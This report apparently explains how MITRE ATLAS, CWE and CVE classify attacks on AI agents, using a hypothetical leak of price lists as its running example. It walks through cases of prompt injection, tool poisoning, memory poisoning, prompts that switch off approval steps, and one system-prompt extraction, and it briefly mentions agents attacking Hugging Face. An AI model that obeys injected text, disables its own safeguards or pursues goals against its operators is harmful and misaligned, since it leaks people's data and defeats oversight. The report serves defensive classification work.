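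MITRE added the maturity field in September 2025. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked in a red team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in another demonstration on a realistic system. It is realized if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. According to Cunningham and Dotter, users can now filter the catalogue by maturity. This is a sensible answer to the dilemma behind ATT&CK's evidence rule, since a team that wants something like ATT&CK's standard can keep only the realized techniques and treat the rest as early warning. Of the 27 agent-only entries, 8 are realized, 16 demonstrated and 3 feasible.

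In July 2025, somebody used an overly permissive access token to add code to Amazon's Q extension for Visual Studio Code. The code was meant to start an AI agent on users' machines and instruct it to delete their files and cloud resources. Amazon released the code to users four days later, but said that a syntax error had stopped it from running. The case matches two techniques that MITRE rates as realized, Deploy AI Agent and Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation. If the rating for data destruction rests on this case, "realized" can include failed attempts.

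Other ratings seem too low. In July 2026, ATLAS still rated indirect prompt injection "demonstrated" rather than "realized". Three months later, MITRE added the same technique to ATT&CK, which normally requires evidence from real operations. ATLAS also contains an incident that appears to qualify as "realized". In June 2025, the security company Check Point reported malware containing text apparently meant to fool AI tools that analyze malware, though it didn't fool the models Check Point tested. A team that hides everything below "realized" would therefore have hidden indirect prompt injection, the central step of the price-list attack.

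The last field gives the identifier of a matching ATT&CK entry. In the July file, 37 of the 178 entries have one, mostly those about ordinary intrusions, such as Valid Accounts. None of the 27 agent-only entries has one. The entry for prompt injection had none either, because ATT&CK had no matching entry until October. Some links are also wrong or at least imprecise. MITRE links both Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion to the same ATT&CK technique, T1211. A company that reports its incidents in ATT&CK's terms therefore has to match attacks on agents to ATT&CK techniques by hand, and two analysts are most likely to choose differently at this step.

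### How the agent techniques accumulated

Only one of the 27 agent-only entries, AI Agent Tool Invocation, is older than September 2025. It covers attackers who get an agent to use its tools for them. MITRE wrote it in 2023 under the name LLM Plugin Compromise.

The first large addition came from a collaboration with Zenity, which had published its own open-source list of attacks on agents. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, which cover corrupting an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools and data it can reach, stealing credentials and other data through it, and sending the data out. MITRE lists 15 for the same release because it also includes Triggered, a form of prompt injection that takes effect when an event occurs in the victim's systems, such as an email arriving.

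MITRE dates the 14 entries to 30 September 2025. Eight list only Agentic AI, and the other six also apply to chatbots and similar systems. The table shows when the agent-only entries appeared.

| Created | Agent-only entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | Making an agent use its tools |
| September 2025 | 8 | Discovering and changing an agent's configuration; collecting and sending out data through tools |
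| November 2025 | 5 | Triggered injection; poisoned data; web pages that bait agents; data destruction; credential theft |
| January 2026 | 3 | Running a poisoned tool; launching an agent in the victim's systems; controlling the victim's agent |
| March 2026 | 5 | Tool poisoning; compromised tool supply; taking over a machine through its agent; finding exploitable code paths; wasting resources |
| April 2026 | 1 | Collecting published configuration files |
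| July 2026 | 4 | The three layers of tool poisoning; publishing poisoned tools |

The whole ATLAS catalogue grew quickly over the same period. In September 2025, MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 26 mitigations. The July 2026 file has 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. Much of the new material came from Secure AI, a project with 16 participating organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. Cunningham and Dotter credit the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also say that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases.

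Frequent releases suit a field where attacks change quickly, but they make old labels harder to interpret. An analyst who recorded "AI Agent Tool Poisoning" in June could not specify which part of the tool was malicious, because ATLAS only added sub-techniques for this on 31 July. Anyone who compares incidents over time should record the ATLAS version with each identifier.

Companies that sell protection for agents supply some of the evidence in ATLAS. This influences what the catalogue contains, though it doesn't make the techniques wrong, and the case studies name the people who carried out each demonstration. Of the 20 case studies numbered AML.CS0035 to AML.CS0054, which MITRE added between November 2025 and March 2026, 15 are exercises and 5 are incidents. In three of the incidents, malware called an AI service or tried to mislead one. Only the other two, the Amazon Q case and a malicious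 email tool, involved an agent's own tools or software, so what the catalogue records about attacks on agents comes mostly from people whose job is to find them.

### Tool poisoning in three layers

In ATLAS, AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) covers built-in integrations, installed packages, remote services, MCP servers and skills. ATLAS defines tool poisoning more broadly than Li and colleagues do, because it includes malicious code and responses as well as malicious descriptions.

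The Definition and Instructions layer (AML.T0110.000) covers all the static text that the model reads about a tool, including the description, parameter names, help text, examples and a skill's instruction file. The model may receive more of this text than the user interface displays, so a person can approve a tool without seeing the harmful part. One tool's description can also change how the agent uses another tool, which practitioners call tool shadowing. MITRE rates this layer as demonstrated.

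Poisoning the Implementation (AML.T0110.001) means changing the tool's code, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. An agent can call an email tool for a good reason and with the right recipient, and the code can then secretly copy the attacker on the message, as the postmark-mcp package did. A filter that inspects the text going into the model would find nothing wrong. To catch the attack, the company using the tool would have to review the code or notice the extra recipient in its mail logs. Deleting the package from a public registry doesn't help users who have already installed it. MITRE rates only this layer of the three as realized.

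In Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002), the tool returns text meant to affect what the model does next. The text might be a false error message, or instructions mixed in with correct results. ATLAS rates the technique only as feasible, which is surprising because anyone who controls a tool's code can choose what it returns. The low rating presumably reflects a shortage of published cases and should not be taken as a sign that the technique is difficult.

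The parent entry has the highest of the three ratings, so a team that plans its tests by parent technique might conclude that criminals already use all three layers. The evidence of real use covers only malicious code.

MITRE places the parent and all three layers under Persistence, the tactic for keeping a foothold, reasoning that a connected tool gives an attacker lasting influence. This fits a tool that stays installed for months, but less so a poisoned tool that does its damage on first use and that the user then removes, because the attacker keeps no foothold.

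Whether the technique applies depends mainly on whether the tool itself is malicious. If a harmless tool returns malicious text from a document or database, the case falls under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), usually along with indirect prompt injection. If the attacker got the text into the company through a public form or mailbox, Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application may also apply. Text that the agent fetches directly from an attacker's website may count as Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078). If the attacker uses a tool package to deliver ordinary malware, without changing how the tool presents itself or works, MITRE suggests treating it as a malicious package or a supply-chain compromise.

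These distinctions lead to different remedies. If a tool is poisoned, the owner of the affected systems has to remove it and check what it did. The owner can keep an uncompromised tool that passed on a bad document, but has to find the document and limit what the agent may do after reading such material.

### Three cases under these rules

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the clearest case with an MCP tool that had instructions hidden in its description. The instructions made an agent read files containing credentials and pass the contents to the tool as an input, which sent the credentials to the server behind the tool. The case falls under Definition and Instructions because the malicious part was in the description.

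Indirect prompt injection also fits, because the model followed instructions in text that came with the tool. MITRE expects this overlap, and its entry on tool poisoning lists prompt injection among the techniques that poisoning often enables. An analyst should record both labels, because "tool poisoning" identifies what the attacker tampered with and "prompt injection" describes how the tampering affected the model. Incident totals should still count this only once.

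A test by the company Backslash is harder to classify. Its researchers built an MCP server that retrieved web pages for Cursor, an AI coding tool. When a user asked for a page containing a malicious prompt, the prompt entered Cursor's context with instructions to run a command that would send out configuration files with credentials. Cursor asked the user for permission first, which could have stopped the attack.

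Although Backslash built the server for the test, the server worked as intended and returned the page's contents. Under MITRE's rules, this is Drive-by Compromise with indirect prompt injection, and the tool was not poisoned. If the server had inserted the same text itself, the case would have been Runtime Response. Cursor would have received identical text either way, so an investigator has to obtain the page independently and compare it with what the tool returned. By then, the attacker may have changed the page.

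The rule is also less clear if the attacker doesn't own the website, for example if the malicious text is in a comment on somebody else's forum. The description of Drive-by Compromise would still fit, because it covers an agent retrieving information from the web. But the entry on poisoned data assigns only "an adversary-controlled website" to Drive-by Compromise, and it includes third-party data services and search indexes in its own scope. Careful analysts could reasonably disagree about which technique applies.

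The support-ticket attack by Cato Networks, described earlier, went through Jira, Atlassian's ticketing system, which the agent accessed through Atlassian's MCP server. The attack is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning because the attacker put malicious content into a data source the victim trusted. It is also Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application because that content entered through a public service desk. MITRE states that both techniques can apply. The attack is not tool poisoning, since the MCP server itself was not malicious.

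The maturity ratings are inconsistent here. ATLAS rates prompt infiltration as demonstrated but data poisoning through a tool as only feasible, even though Cato's attack appears to demonstrate both on a commercial product. A company that ranks its work by maturity would treat the same attack as more or less urgent depending on which label its analyst chose.

Several labels can also fit one attack because ATLAS has separate entries for the stages, from the creation of a poisoned tool to the harm it does. An attacker publishes the tool (AML.T0115.002), and the victim acquires it through a compromised supply chain (AML.T0010.005). If the attacker first releases a clean version and makes it malicious after people have come to rely on it, that is a "rug pull" (AML.T0109). There are also entries for running the tool (AML.T0011.002), its poisoned behaviour and the resulting theft. ATT&CK divides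 intrusions into stages in the same way. A short incident report that only lists six identifiers would be hard to follow without the order of events. ATLAS's own case studies show this order by numbering the steps.

### Memory, configuration and control

AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) covers attacks that continue to affect an agent after it has read the malicious text. It has two forms. In Memory, the attacker gets the system to save a false fact or an instruction for later sessions. Embrace the Red did this to ChatGPT in 2024 by hiding a prompt in a shared Google document, and the false memories persisted in later conversations. In Thread, the instructions last for one conversation. That can be a long time in a shared workplace channel, where one person's message may affect how the agent answers everyone else.

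For the correspondence agent, poisoned memory would have been worse than the original leak. The stranger could have made the agent note that an outside address belongs to a colleague, and the agent might then have sent that address every new price list. Deleting the original email wouldn't undo this. MITRE recommends recording the source of each memory and keeping earlier versions, so that an owner can find suspicious notes and restore a clean state.

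Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) covers changes to the files that determine an agent's instructions, tools and safeguards. A change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that uses the files. For example, an attacker could redirect a tool to a malicious service or turn off the requirement that a person approve risky actions. ATLAS lists the technique under both Persistence and Defense Evasion. Defenders can detect these changes more easily than changes to memory, because configuration files change rarely and ordinary monitoring software can report when one does.

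An attacker who keeps control of an agent can use it for command and control, the tactic for sending orders to compromised systems. ATLAS lists this technique as AI Agent (AML.T0108) and rates it "demonstrated". The security company HiddenLayer showed it on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on its user's computer. The agent can fetch the attacker's next commands from the internet and carry them out with its own tools, so the attacker may not need to install a separate program.

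This technique is easy to confuse with AI Service API (AML.T0096), which MITRE rates as realized, because a headline about "AI used for command and control" could refer to either. In 2025, Microsoft's incident investigators found malware, which they named SesameOp, that received commands and returned results through an OpenAI API. This made its traffic look like normal use of an AI service. The malware was already on the computer and used OpenAI's service to pass messages, and nobody had taken over an agent. A defender could therefore look for it with the usual methods.

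### Where ATLAS still fits badly

ATLAS's techniques have changed faster than the definitions of its tactics. The definition of Defense Evasion, which MITRE last revised in April 2025, describes an attacker who wants to avoid "AI-enabled security software". The tactic now includes altering an agent's configuration and delaying injected instructions, neither of which requires the victim to have such software. The definition of Execution still begins with running "malicious code embedded in AI artifacts or software", although the tactic includes prompt injection, which may involve no code. The definition of Exfiltration begins with the theft of AI artifacts or information about the AI system. The stolen price lists are neither, although a later sentence mentions data from the victim's network in general.

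An experienced analyst will read the technique and ignore the outdated wording, but someone new to ATLAS starts with the tactics and could easily conclude from their definitions that an ordinary office agent is outside its scope. ATLAS also still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, while MITRE split that tactic in two in ATT&CK in April 2026, so coverage charts for the two catalogues no longer match.

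Lists of what ATLAS lacks go out of date quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a gap analysis in March 2026, and 26 of the 178 entries in the July file date from 30 March or later. ATLAS already has tactics for two supposed gaps. Command and Control has been a tactic since April 2024 and has four techniques. Lateral Movement, which covers attackers spreading from one system to another, was added in October 2025. According to its definition, agents often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

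Lateral movement between agents is a more genuine gap. The Lateral Movement tactic includes AI Agent Tool Invocation, which an attacker could use to reach another system through an agent's tools. ATLAS also has an entry for prompts that spread to other models by copying themselves into a model's output. But no technique deals specifically with one agent deceiving another through messages. An analyst can describe such a case as indirect prompt injection, because the second agent reads the first one's message as outside text, but this description omits that the second agent may have had good reason to trust the first.

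ATLAS also offers less help with detection than ATT&CK. Its technique entries have no detection field and nothing like ATT&CK's descriptions of event sequences. The closest substitute is a mitigation called AI Telemetry Logging, in which MITRE advises companies to log a model's inputs and outputs, and an agent's intermediate steps, use of data and tools, and identity. The correspondence agent's owner would have needed most of these records to reconstruct the leak, but would still have to work out which patterns in them should trigger an alarm.

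ATLAS describes adversaries, as ATT&CK does. Its entries would help Hugging Face describe some of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but they assume an attacker with an aim. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, instead ranks risks for people who build and run agents. Two of its categories, cascading failures and rogue agents, can involve no outside attacker, and another covers insecure communication between agents. Other categories correspond closely to ATLAS techniques. For example, goal hijacking corresponds to prompt injection, and memory and context poisoning to the technique of nearly the same name. The OWASP list works well as an agenda for a design review, but its ten categories are too broad for recording an incident. "Supply chain vulnerabilities" would cover both a malicious description and a hidden email recipient,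 whereas an investigator could use ATLAS to record which of the two they found.

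## CWE: whether prompt injection is a kind of software mistake

The team can use ATT&CK and ATLAS to record what the stranger did to get the price lists. To have the agent repaired, the team also has to name what was wrong with it, which is what CWE is for. Since November 2024, CWE has had an entry close to this case, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" (an LLM is a large language model). It is unclear whether this entry describes the mistake that led to the leak. If it doesn't, the repair may be assigned to the wrong developers.

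### How CWE divides up mistakes

CWE arranges weaknesses by how specific they are. Pillars are the most abstract, followed by classes, which usually apply to any language or technology. Bases are specific enough for a developer to look for the mistake and prevent it, and variants belong to a particular language or technology. For example, command injection (CWE-77) is a class covering any program that builds a command from outside input and fails to stop the input from changing the command. OS command injection (CWE-78) is a base because it deals only with commands to the operating system.

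CWE-1427 is also a base, and MITRE files it under command injection. MITRE prefers bases as labels for actual vulnerabilities. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), CWE staff discussed common labelling problems in a podcast in May, especially choosing entries that are too broad. They advised people to look for the underlying weakness and not just the impact.

An entry also has to name a mistake, not an attack, so titles tend to begin with words such as "improper", "missing" or "unrestricted". With older flaws such as command injection and code injection, the attack and the mistake nearly always go together, so CWE's titles include the attack's name in brackets. The title of CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, doesn't mention prompt injection. MITRE's entry lists it only as an alternate, "attack-oriented" term, which applies whether the attack works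 because of this weakness or another one. Somebody who reports "a prompt injection" has therefore described an attack and still has to find the weakness.

### The April 2026 view of AI weaknesses

On 30 April 2026, MITRE published CWE-1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a "view" that gathers existing entries on one subject. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses that CWE had at the time, four of them specific to AI. MITRE wrote no new weaknesses for it. Analysts may use the view to find a label, but they may not use CWE-1448 itself as the label.

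| Entry | The mistake | In the price-list leak |
|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 (class) | A system that recognises images, sound or similar input doesn't detect or handle input that someone has altered to mislead it | Doesn't apply |
| CWE-1426 (base) | A product uses a generative model, whose behaviour nobody can directly control, without properly checking the output | The software sent whatever email the model asked for |
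| CWE-1427 (base) | A product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell the data from the developer's instructions | The stranger's message reached the model alongside the system instructions |
| CWE-1434 (base) | A product runs a model with settings that cause too many wrong or unexpected outputs | Only if the settings made the model more likely to obey the message |

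The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses, such as path traversal, cross-site scripting and missing authorisation, that also occur in products with AI. MITRE puts them in a second group, for weaknesses that are frequent in software without AI. This group also includes CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434, even though they can't occur without a model. MITRE expects to revise the view often.

One of the ordinary entries, CWE-250 (Execution with Unnecessary Privileges), has the alternate name "Excessive Agency". OWASP uses the same phrase for one of the main risks of language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third on OWASP's 2026 list and prompt injection ranks first.

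CWE-250, which covers unnecessary privileges, only partly matches the idea of too much agency. If the company used its correspondence agent only for summaries, the agent didn't need permission to send mail, and CWE-250 describes the mistake well. But if the agent was also supposed to answer suppliers, it needed permission both to read and to send mail. The problem then was that it could send a confidential attachment to a stranger without anyone's approval. Most people would call that too much agency, but CWE-250 doesn't address how much an agent may do without approval. CWE-1426 fits this case better, because a check on the outgoing message would have stopped the leak.

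### Escaping a query and escaping a prompt

"Neutralization" means treating input so that it can't change the command that contains it. SQL has two established ways to do this. Escaping marks each special character, so that the database reads the apostrophe in O'Reilly as part of the name. This works because SQL has a short, fixed list of special characters, but a programmer who forgets to escape one field leaves that field open to injection. Parameterised queries, described earlier, avoid that risk by keeping the name out of the command.

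Some of this applies to prompts. Developers often use tags to mark the parts of a prompt, and software can remove imitation tags from outside text. Sanitisation failed in roughly this way in Kiro Web, an Amazon service with hosted development environments. Amazon's record from November 2026 (CVE-2026-136267) describes poor handling of content that mixed data with markup, which allowed an outsider to run commands in a customer's environment when certain models were used. But a plain English request for the price lists in a supplier's message has no special characters to remove.

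The best-known statement of this difference is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it makes people expect a similar fix. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers use labels, training and attack detection to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself doesn't make. David C thinks it quite possible that none of these methods will ever work as completely as parameterised queries do.

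David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a confused deputy, as described earlier, that nobody can fully fix. Developers should assume that some attacks will get through and use ordinary software to limit what the model can then do. One simple rule, which David C credits to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Under this rule, the correspondence agent couldn't have opened the price lists while handling the stranger's message, because the stranger had no right to see them.

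The text of CWE-1427 is inconsistent on the same question. MITRE writes that a model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious, but it also recommends cleaning the input so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters", and rates this as highly effective. That rating would make sense for SQL, but for prompts, David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because attackers can reword them.

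The entry's two code examples show where cleaning input works. In the first, a program asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and a user adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the numbers. The corrected program accepts only "CWE-" followed by digits. This neutralises the input as reliably as anything available for SQL, but it's only possible because the program needs nothing except two numbers. It wouldn't work for the correspondence agent, which has to accept whole letters.

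In the second example, an agent that tells jokes has a secret token in its system instructions and reveals it when a user asks. MITRE first suggests adding an instruction not to reveal the token. It says this significantly reduces the risk, but warns that only thorough testing and continuous monitoring could confirm that the agent no longer reveals it. MITRE then suggests a better design, which is to keep secrets out of the instructions. This protects the token however the model behaves, without neutralising any input.

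CWE-1427 can still be useful, because a weakness can be worth naming before anybody has a complete remedy. Its main problem is the word "neutralization", which suggests that a developer who tried harder could have made the input safe. MITRE worded CWE-1039 more carefully, using "inadequate detection or handling" of misleading input in the title. From a similar title for CWE-1427, developers would understand that they should reduce the risk and prepare for failures, both of which they can do.

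### When the text comes from somebody else

The leak was an indirect injection, and MITRE is unsure whether CWE-1427 covers those. It advises using this label only when the mistake lies in how the product builds the prompt. If the main concern is that a prompt included third-party material the product should never have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", MITRE says the root cause may be a different weakness. The same applies to jailbreaks and to secrets that end up in a prompt by accident. MITRE doesn't say which entries to use instead.

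For the leak, this advice does not point to a single weakness. The company wanted its agent to read mail from strangers, so accepting the message was not a mistake. The mistake was either presenting the message to the model in a way that made it look like an instruction (CWE-1427) or carrying out the resulting request without a check (CWE-1426). CWE allows an analyst to record both as a chain, in which one weakness leads to another. Two of the entry's four real examples are such chains, and in one of them a prompt injection leads to code injection.

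The organisations that publish CVE records often use CWE-1427 for indirect injection anyway. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which collects the records with this label, includes one for HCL's AION software that gives indirect prompt injection as the cause and has no other label. The choice is understandable because CWE-1427 is the only entry in the view with "prompt injection" as an alternate name, so anybody who searches for the attack will find it first.

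The label also doesn't show who should fix the weakness. According to MITRE, it can arise in an application's design, in its code or settings, when a developer connects the model to it, or in the model's training. The agent's maker usually controls all of these except the training, which only the model's developer can change.

### Two records with the same label

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools is a package of ready-made tools for agents. One of them runs Python code and normally asks a person for approval first. In versions before 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through another one and pass a setting that turned off the approval step. An attacker could then run code on the agent's machine. Amazon published CVE-2026-78379 for this flaw in August 2026, with CWE-1427 as its only label, according to GCVE.

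That label points to the prompt, but Amazon's mistake was to let the model control the setting. The approval step exists to catch improper actions by the model, and a model that misinterpreted an honest request could have skipped it too. Developers can put such a setting out of the model's reach with ordinary code, and this will work even if prompt injection is never solved. CWE-807, an older entry for security decisions that rely on untrusted input, fits better.

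The choice of label may have made similar flaws easier to miss. vuln.today's page of the same name describes an earlier flaw in the package, published on 3 August, that let a prompt turn off the approval requirement for shell commands. On 28 October, Amazon published another, which let a prompt turn off the masking of passwords and keys. In all three cases, the model could switch off a safeguard meant to restrain it, but the label on all three records, CWE-1427, gives a developer no reason to check the other tools for a similar switch.

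Before version 1.71.0, Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, automatically loaded prompt templates from any project a user opened. These files could replace the system instructions of Theia's AI agent, so an attacker only had to publish a project with such a file and wait for somebody to open it. GCVE's copy of the record, CVE-2026-46580, lists CWE-1427 and also CWE-829, which covers products that include functionality from an untrusted source.

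In Theia, the attacker's text reached the model as system instructions, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have obeyed it. The actual mistake was CWE-829, Inclusion of Functionality from Untrusted Control Sphere. An editor can avoid it by ignoring project files that supply system instructions until the user says the project is trustworthy.

The same Theia release fixed another flaw, CVE-2026-44688, that fits CWE-1427 much better. The agent included file and folder names in its prompt without distinguishing them from system instructions, so it could follow instructions in a folder's name. Eclipse gave both records the same two labels, so the labels alone don't distinguish the flaws. CWE 5.0, which MITRE released in October 2026, can at least mark two entries as overlapping.

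Some records with the label have nothing to do with AI. The page of the same name from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed 32 records in early December. One of them describes how a user of the IBM i operating system could gain administrator privileges because of an "unqualified library call". vuln.today lists a similar flaw in a Johnson Controls product, where an attacker could get the software to load the wrong file. Both labels are most likely typing errors for CWE-427, which covers programs that look for files in places an attacker can control. With so few records, even two such errors would noticeably distort a count of prompt injection flaws.

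### What CWE may be missing

Critics say CWE lacks entries for poisoned memory, authority delegated to agents, and agents that pursue the wrong goal. The April view has no entry named after any of these.

MITRE answers this kind of criticism in a research note on the view. It admits that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them, partly because most research has been about the attacks. But CWE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether that comes from design, code, configuration or the data that shaped a model. MITRE therefore considers the line between control and data less fundamental than many people in AI believe. It adds that the weaknesses behind many public reports about AI are found in most kinds of software.

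Several records support MITRE on that last point. One of them, CVE-2026-44717, has "Prompt Injection to RCE" (remote code execution) in its title and concerns a calculator tool that agents reach through MCP. According to the description, the tool ran mathematical expressions as program code without checking them properly. A person could have exploited the same mistake by typing an expression into the tool by hand, and CWE-94 (code injection) covers the mistake completely.

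A flaw in the desktop assistant OpenHuman, CVE-2026-54142, is closer to the price-list leak. According to vuln.today, an attacker's message to a connected Gmail account could steer background agents into sending email or disclosing data. The software had an approval step, but treated anything outside a live chat as already approved. The attack worked only if the model followed the attacker's instructions, but the part a developer could reliably fix was a missing authorisation check, CWE-862. CWE-862 is in the April view, but the CVE record is filed under CWE-1427.

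The evidence on delegation is more mixed. In October, GitLab fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-96893) that let one user insert text into the instructions of an AI agent. The agent could then run commands that appeared to come from somebody else. CWE-1427, the only label on the record, covers how the text got in but not the agent acting in the wrong person's name. CWE does have an entry for confused deputies, CWE-441, and David C links to it, but MITRE left it out of the April view. The view also lacks CWE-829, the better label for the Theia flaw. On delegation, the critics are right about the view but mostly wrong about CWE as a whole, and MITRE could fix much of the problem by adding a few existing entries to the view.

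Memory is a better example for the critics. The record for a flaw in the memory code of the agent DeepSeek-Reasonix (CVE-2026-123653) combines CWE-1427 with CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. This describes a program that loads a document it shouldn't reasonably well. It fits less well when an agent reads a stranger's message, writes a note about it and later relies on the note as its own. The mistake there is storing a claim without its source, so a later session can't tell the stranger's words from the owner's. A developer could look for that mistake and prevent it, as CWE's definition of a base requires, but none of the 17 entries in the view describes it.

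Goal failures are the hardest to fit into CWE. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their behaviour was plainly insecure, so MITRE's definition would seem to cover it. But "the agent pursued the wrong goal" describes a result and doesn't show developers what to do differently. CWE-1426 offers some help, since it recommends checking a model's output before acting on it. CWE 5.0 also lets MITRE record that a weakness arises during training, and CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 already uses this for models whose training didn't allow for malicious input. To write an entry for goal failures, MITRE would need to know which choices in training or design tend to cause them, and according to its research note, industry work on such weaknesses is still in its early stages.

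## CVE: when a flaw in an agent receives a number

If the flaw behind the leaked price lists had a CVE number, other companies that run the same agent could look up whether they have the flaw and what to do about it. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) follows the CVE Program's operational rules when deciding whether to assign a number. The current version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026. There is no separate procedure for AI, and a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence.

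The CVE rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second half of the definition is broader and covers "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation" of a security policy, even an implicit one. The CNA therefore has to find a product, a weakness and a violated security property. It also has to identify what is affected and be the right CNA to assign the number.

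The table shows how these tests apply to an injection like the one in the price-list case, a jailbreak, and a flaw in a hosted agent that the supplier fixes on its own servers.

| Test | Injection that leaks data | Jailbreak | Hosted agent, repaired by its supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Yes, if outsiders could buy or download the agent | Yes, the chatbot or model | Yes |
| Weakness | Usually, if little besides the model's judgement protected the data | Usually only an imperfect defence | Depends on the flaw |
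| Security property | Confidentiality | Usually none | Depends on the flaw |
| Affected version | Often a version range | Hard to state | Usually dates |
| Assigner | The agent's supplier, if it is a CNA | The developer, which may exclude jailbreaks | The supplier, which may decline |

### A product with a weakness

CNAs should not assign CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This rule isn't specific to AI, but it excludes many in-house agents. The company's correspondence agent meets the condition if the company bought it. If its own staff built the agent, nobody else can be running it, so the flaw shouldn't get a number, however serious the leak was. A flaw in a public component, such as the mail tool, could still get one.

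Flaws in hosted services are eligible for CVE numbers. A presentation on the new rules at an October 2024 workshop for CNAs summed up the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", according to notes by the CVE Program (2024).

The most important rule on weaknesses for prompt injection is that getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation technique should not count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Suppose the agent's maker had included a filter for malicious mail, and the stranger had reworded the message until it got through. The filter's failure alone would not qualify for a CVE number. But if the filter was the only barrier between a stranger's message and the confidential files, the lack of a second barrier would be a weakness for which the maker was responsible.

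Until August 2026, this rule depended more on what suppliers promised. The CVE Program's 2024 version made an exception for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails to. The new text drops the reference to such claims, so it may be harder to hold a supplier to its advertising. But a critic can now argue that a filter is "fundamentally ineffective" if any patient attacker can reword a message to get past it. The rules don't specify how often a defence must fail before it meets that description.

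Whether a flaw receives a CVE number can also depend on default settings. CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if they are surprising or allow direct exploitation, although they may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known. They should not assign a number when an authorised user made a well-documented change to the settings. If the correspondence agent shipped with permission to read outside mail and send files without approval, those defaults are probably a vulnerability. If the maker required approval and the company turned that requirement off, the change probably does not count as one.

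### A violated security property

The leak passes this test easily, because confidential files left the company. A flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, also passes, because it let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). The GitLab record, in GCVE's *CWE 1427*, is as conventional as Drupal's. It gives three ranges of affected versions, starting at 16.0, 17.7 and 17.8, and the release that ends each range.

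A jailbreak usually fails the test. A user who gets a chatbot to write something forbidden receives text but gains no access to anyone else's data. This breaks the developer's content rules, but those are hard to call a security policy. OpenAI (2025), a CNA for its own products, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy and takes reports about them through other channels.

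Some cases are borderline. In November 2026, the security company VulnCheck assigned CVE-2026-126767 to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree. A logged-in user could tell the product's chat assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden system instructions. Many people would call that a jailbreak. VulnCheck recorded an impact on confidentiality, presumably because users were not supposed to see the instructions, but rated it low. It also warned that the instructions would help an attacker write further injections. Another CNA could reasonably have decided that instructions without secrets are not worth protecting.

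The same trick matters much more if the agent has access that its user lacks. Regardless of what the method is called, a user who tricks the agent into opening a colleague's files has violated confidentiality.

### Affected versions and five named models

A CVE record may identify the affected product by dates instead of version numbers, so it can describe a hosted agent, which has no version that a customer can look up. In the record for Kiro Web, Amazon gives the affected range as 18 May to 30 October 2026.

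But the Kiro Web flaw, which could let outsiders run commands in a customer's environment, also depended on the model. Amazon writes in the full record, reproduced on CIRCL's page for MITRE's CWE-1427, that the agent had to be running one of certain models, such as Qwen3-coder-next, GLM-5, DeepSeek v3.2, and MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5. The agent also had to repeat the attacker's content back to the user.

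Amazon names the models only in the prose description. The structured fields, which scanners and databases read, list a single product and the range of dates. Software that reads only those fields can't distinguish a customer who used GLM-5 all summer from one who never used any of the five models. The description also introduces the models with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. The description has the flaw ending before 30 October, but the date range includes that day.

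Listing the five models as affected products would have been misleading in a different way. Everyone who runs GLM-5 would have received a warning about their model, although the fault Amazon describes was in how Kiro Web processed content. The record format can also limit an entry to cases where two products occur together, which analysts already do for software that is vulnerable only on a particular operating system. This would suit Kiro Web well, but only if the models had standard product identifiers and each name always referred to the same version of a model. A provider that updates a hosted model without renaming it would break the second condition.

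The CVE rules require a special tag on a record whose products exist only as fully hosted services. Kiro Web's record lacks this tag, although its description refers to a "hosted development environment". According to the record, customers don't need to do anything. They may still want to check what happened in their environments between May and October, but they couldn't have known to do so until Amazon published the record on 25 November, almost four weeks after the affected period ended.

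### Who assigns the number, and who may decline

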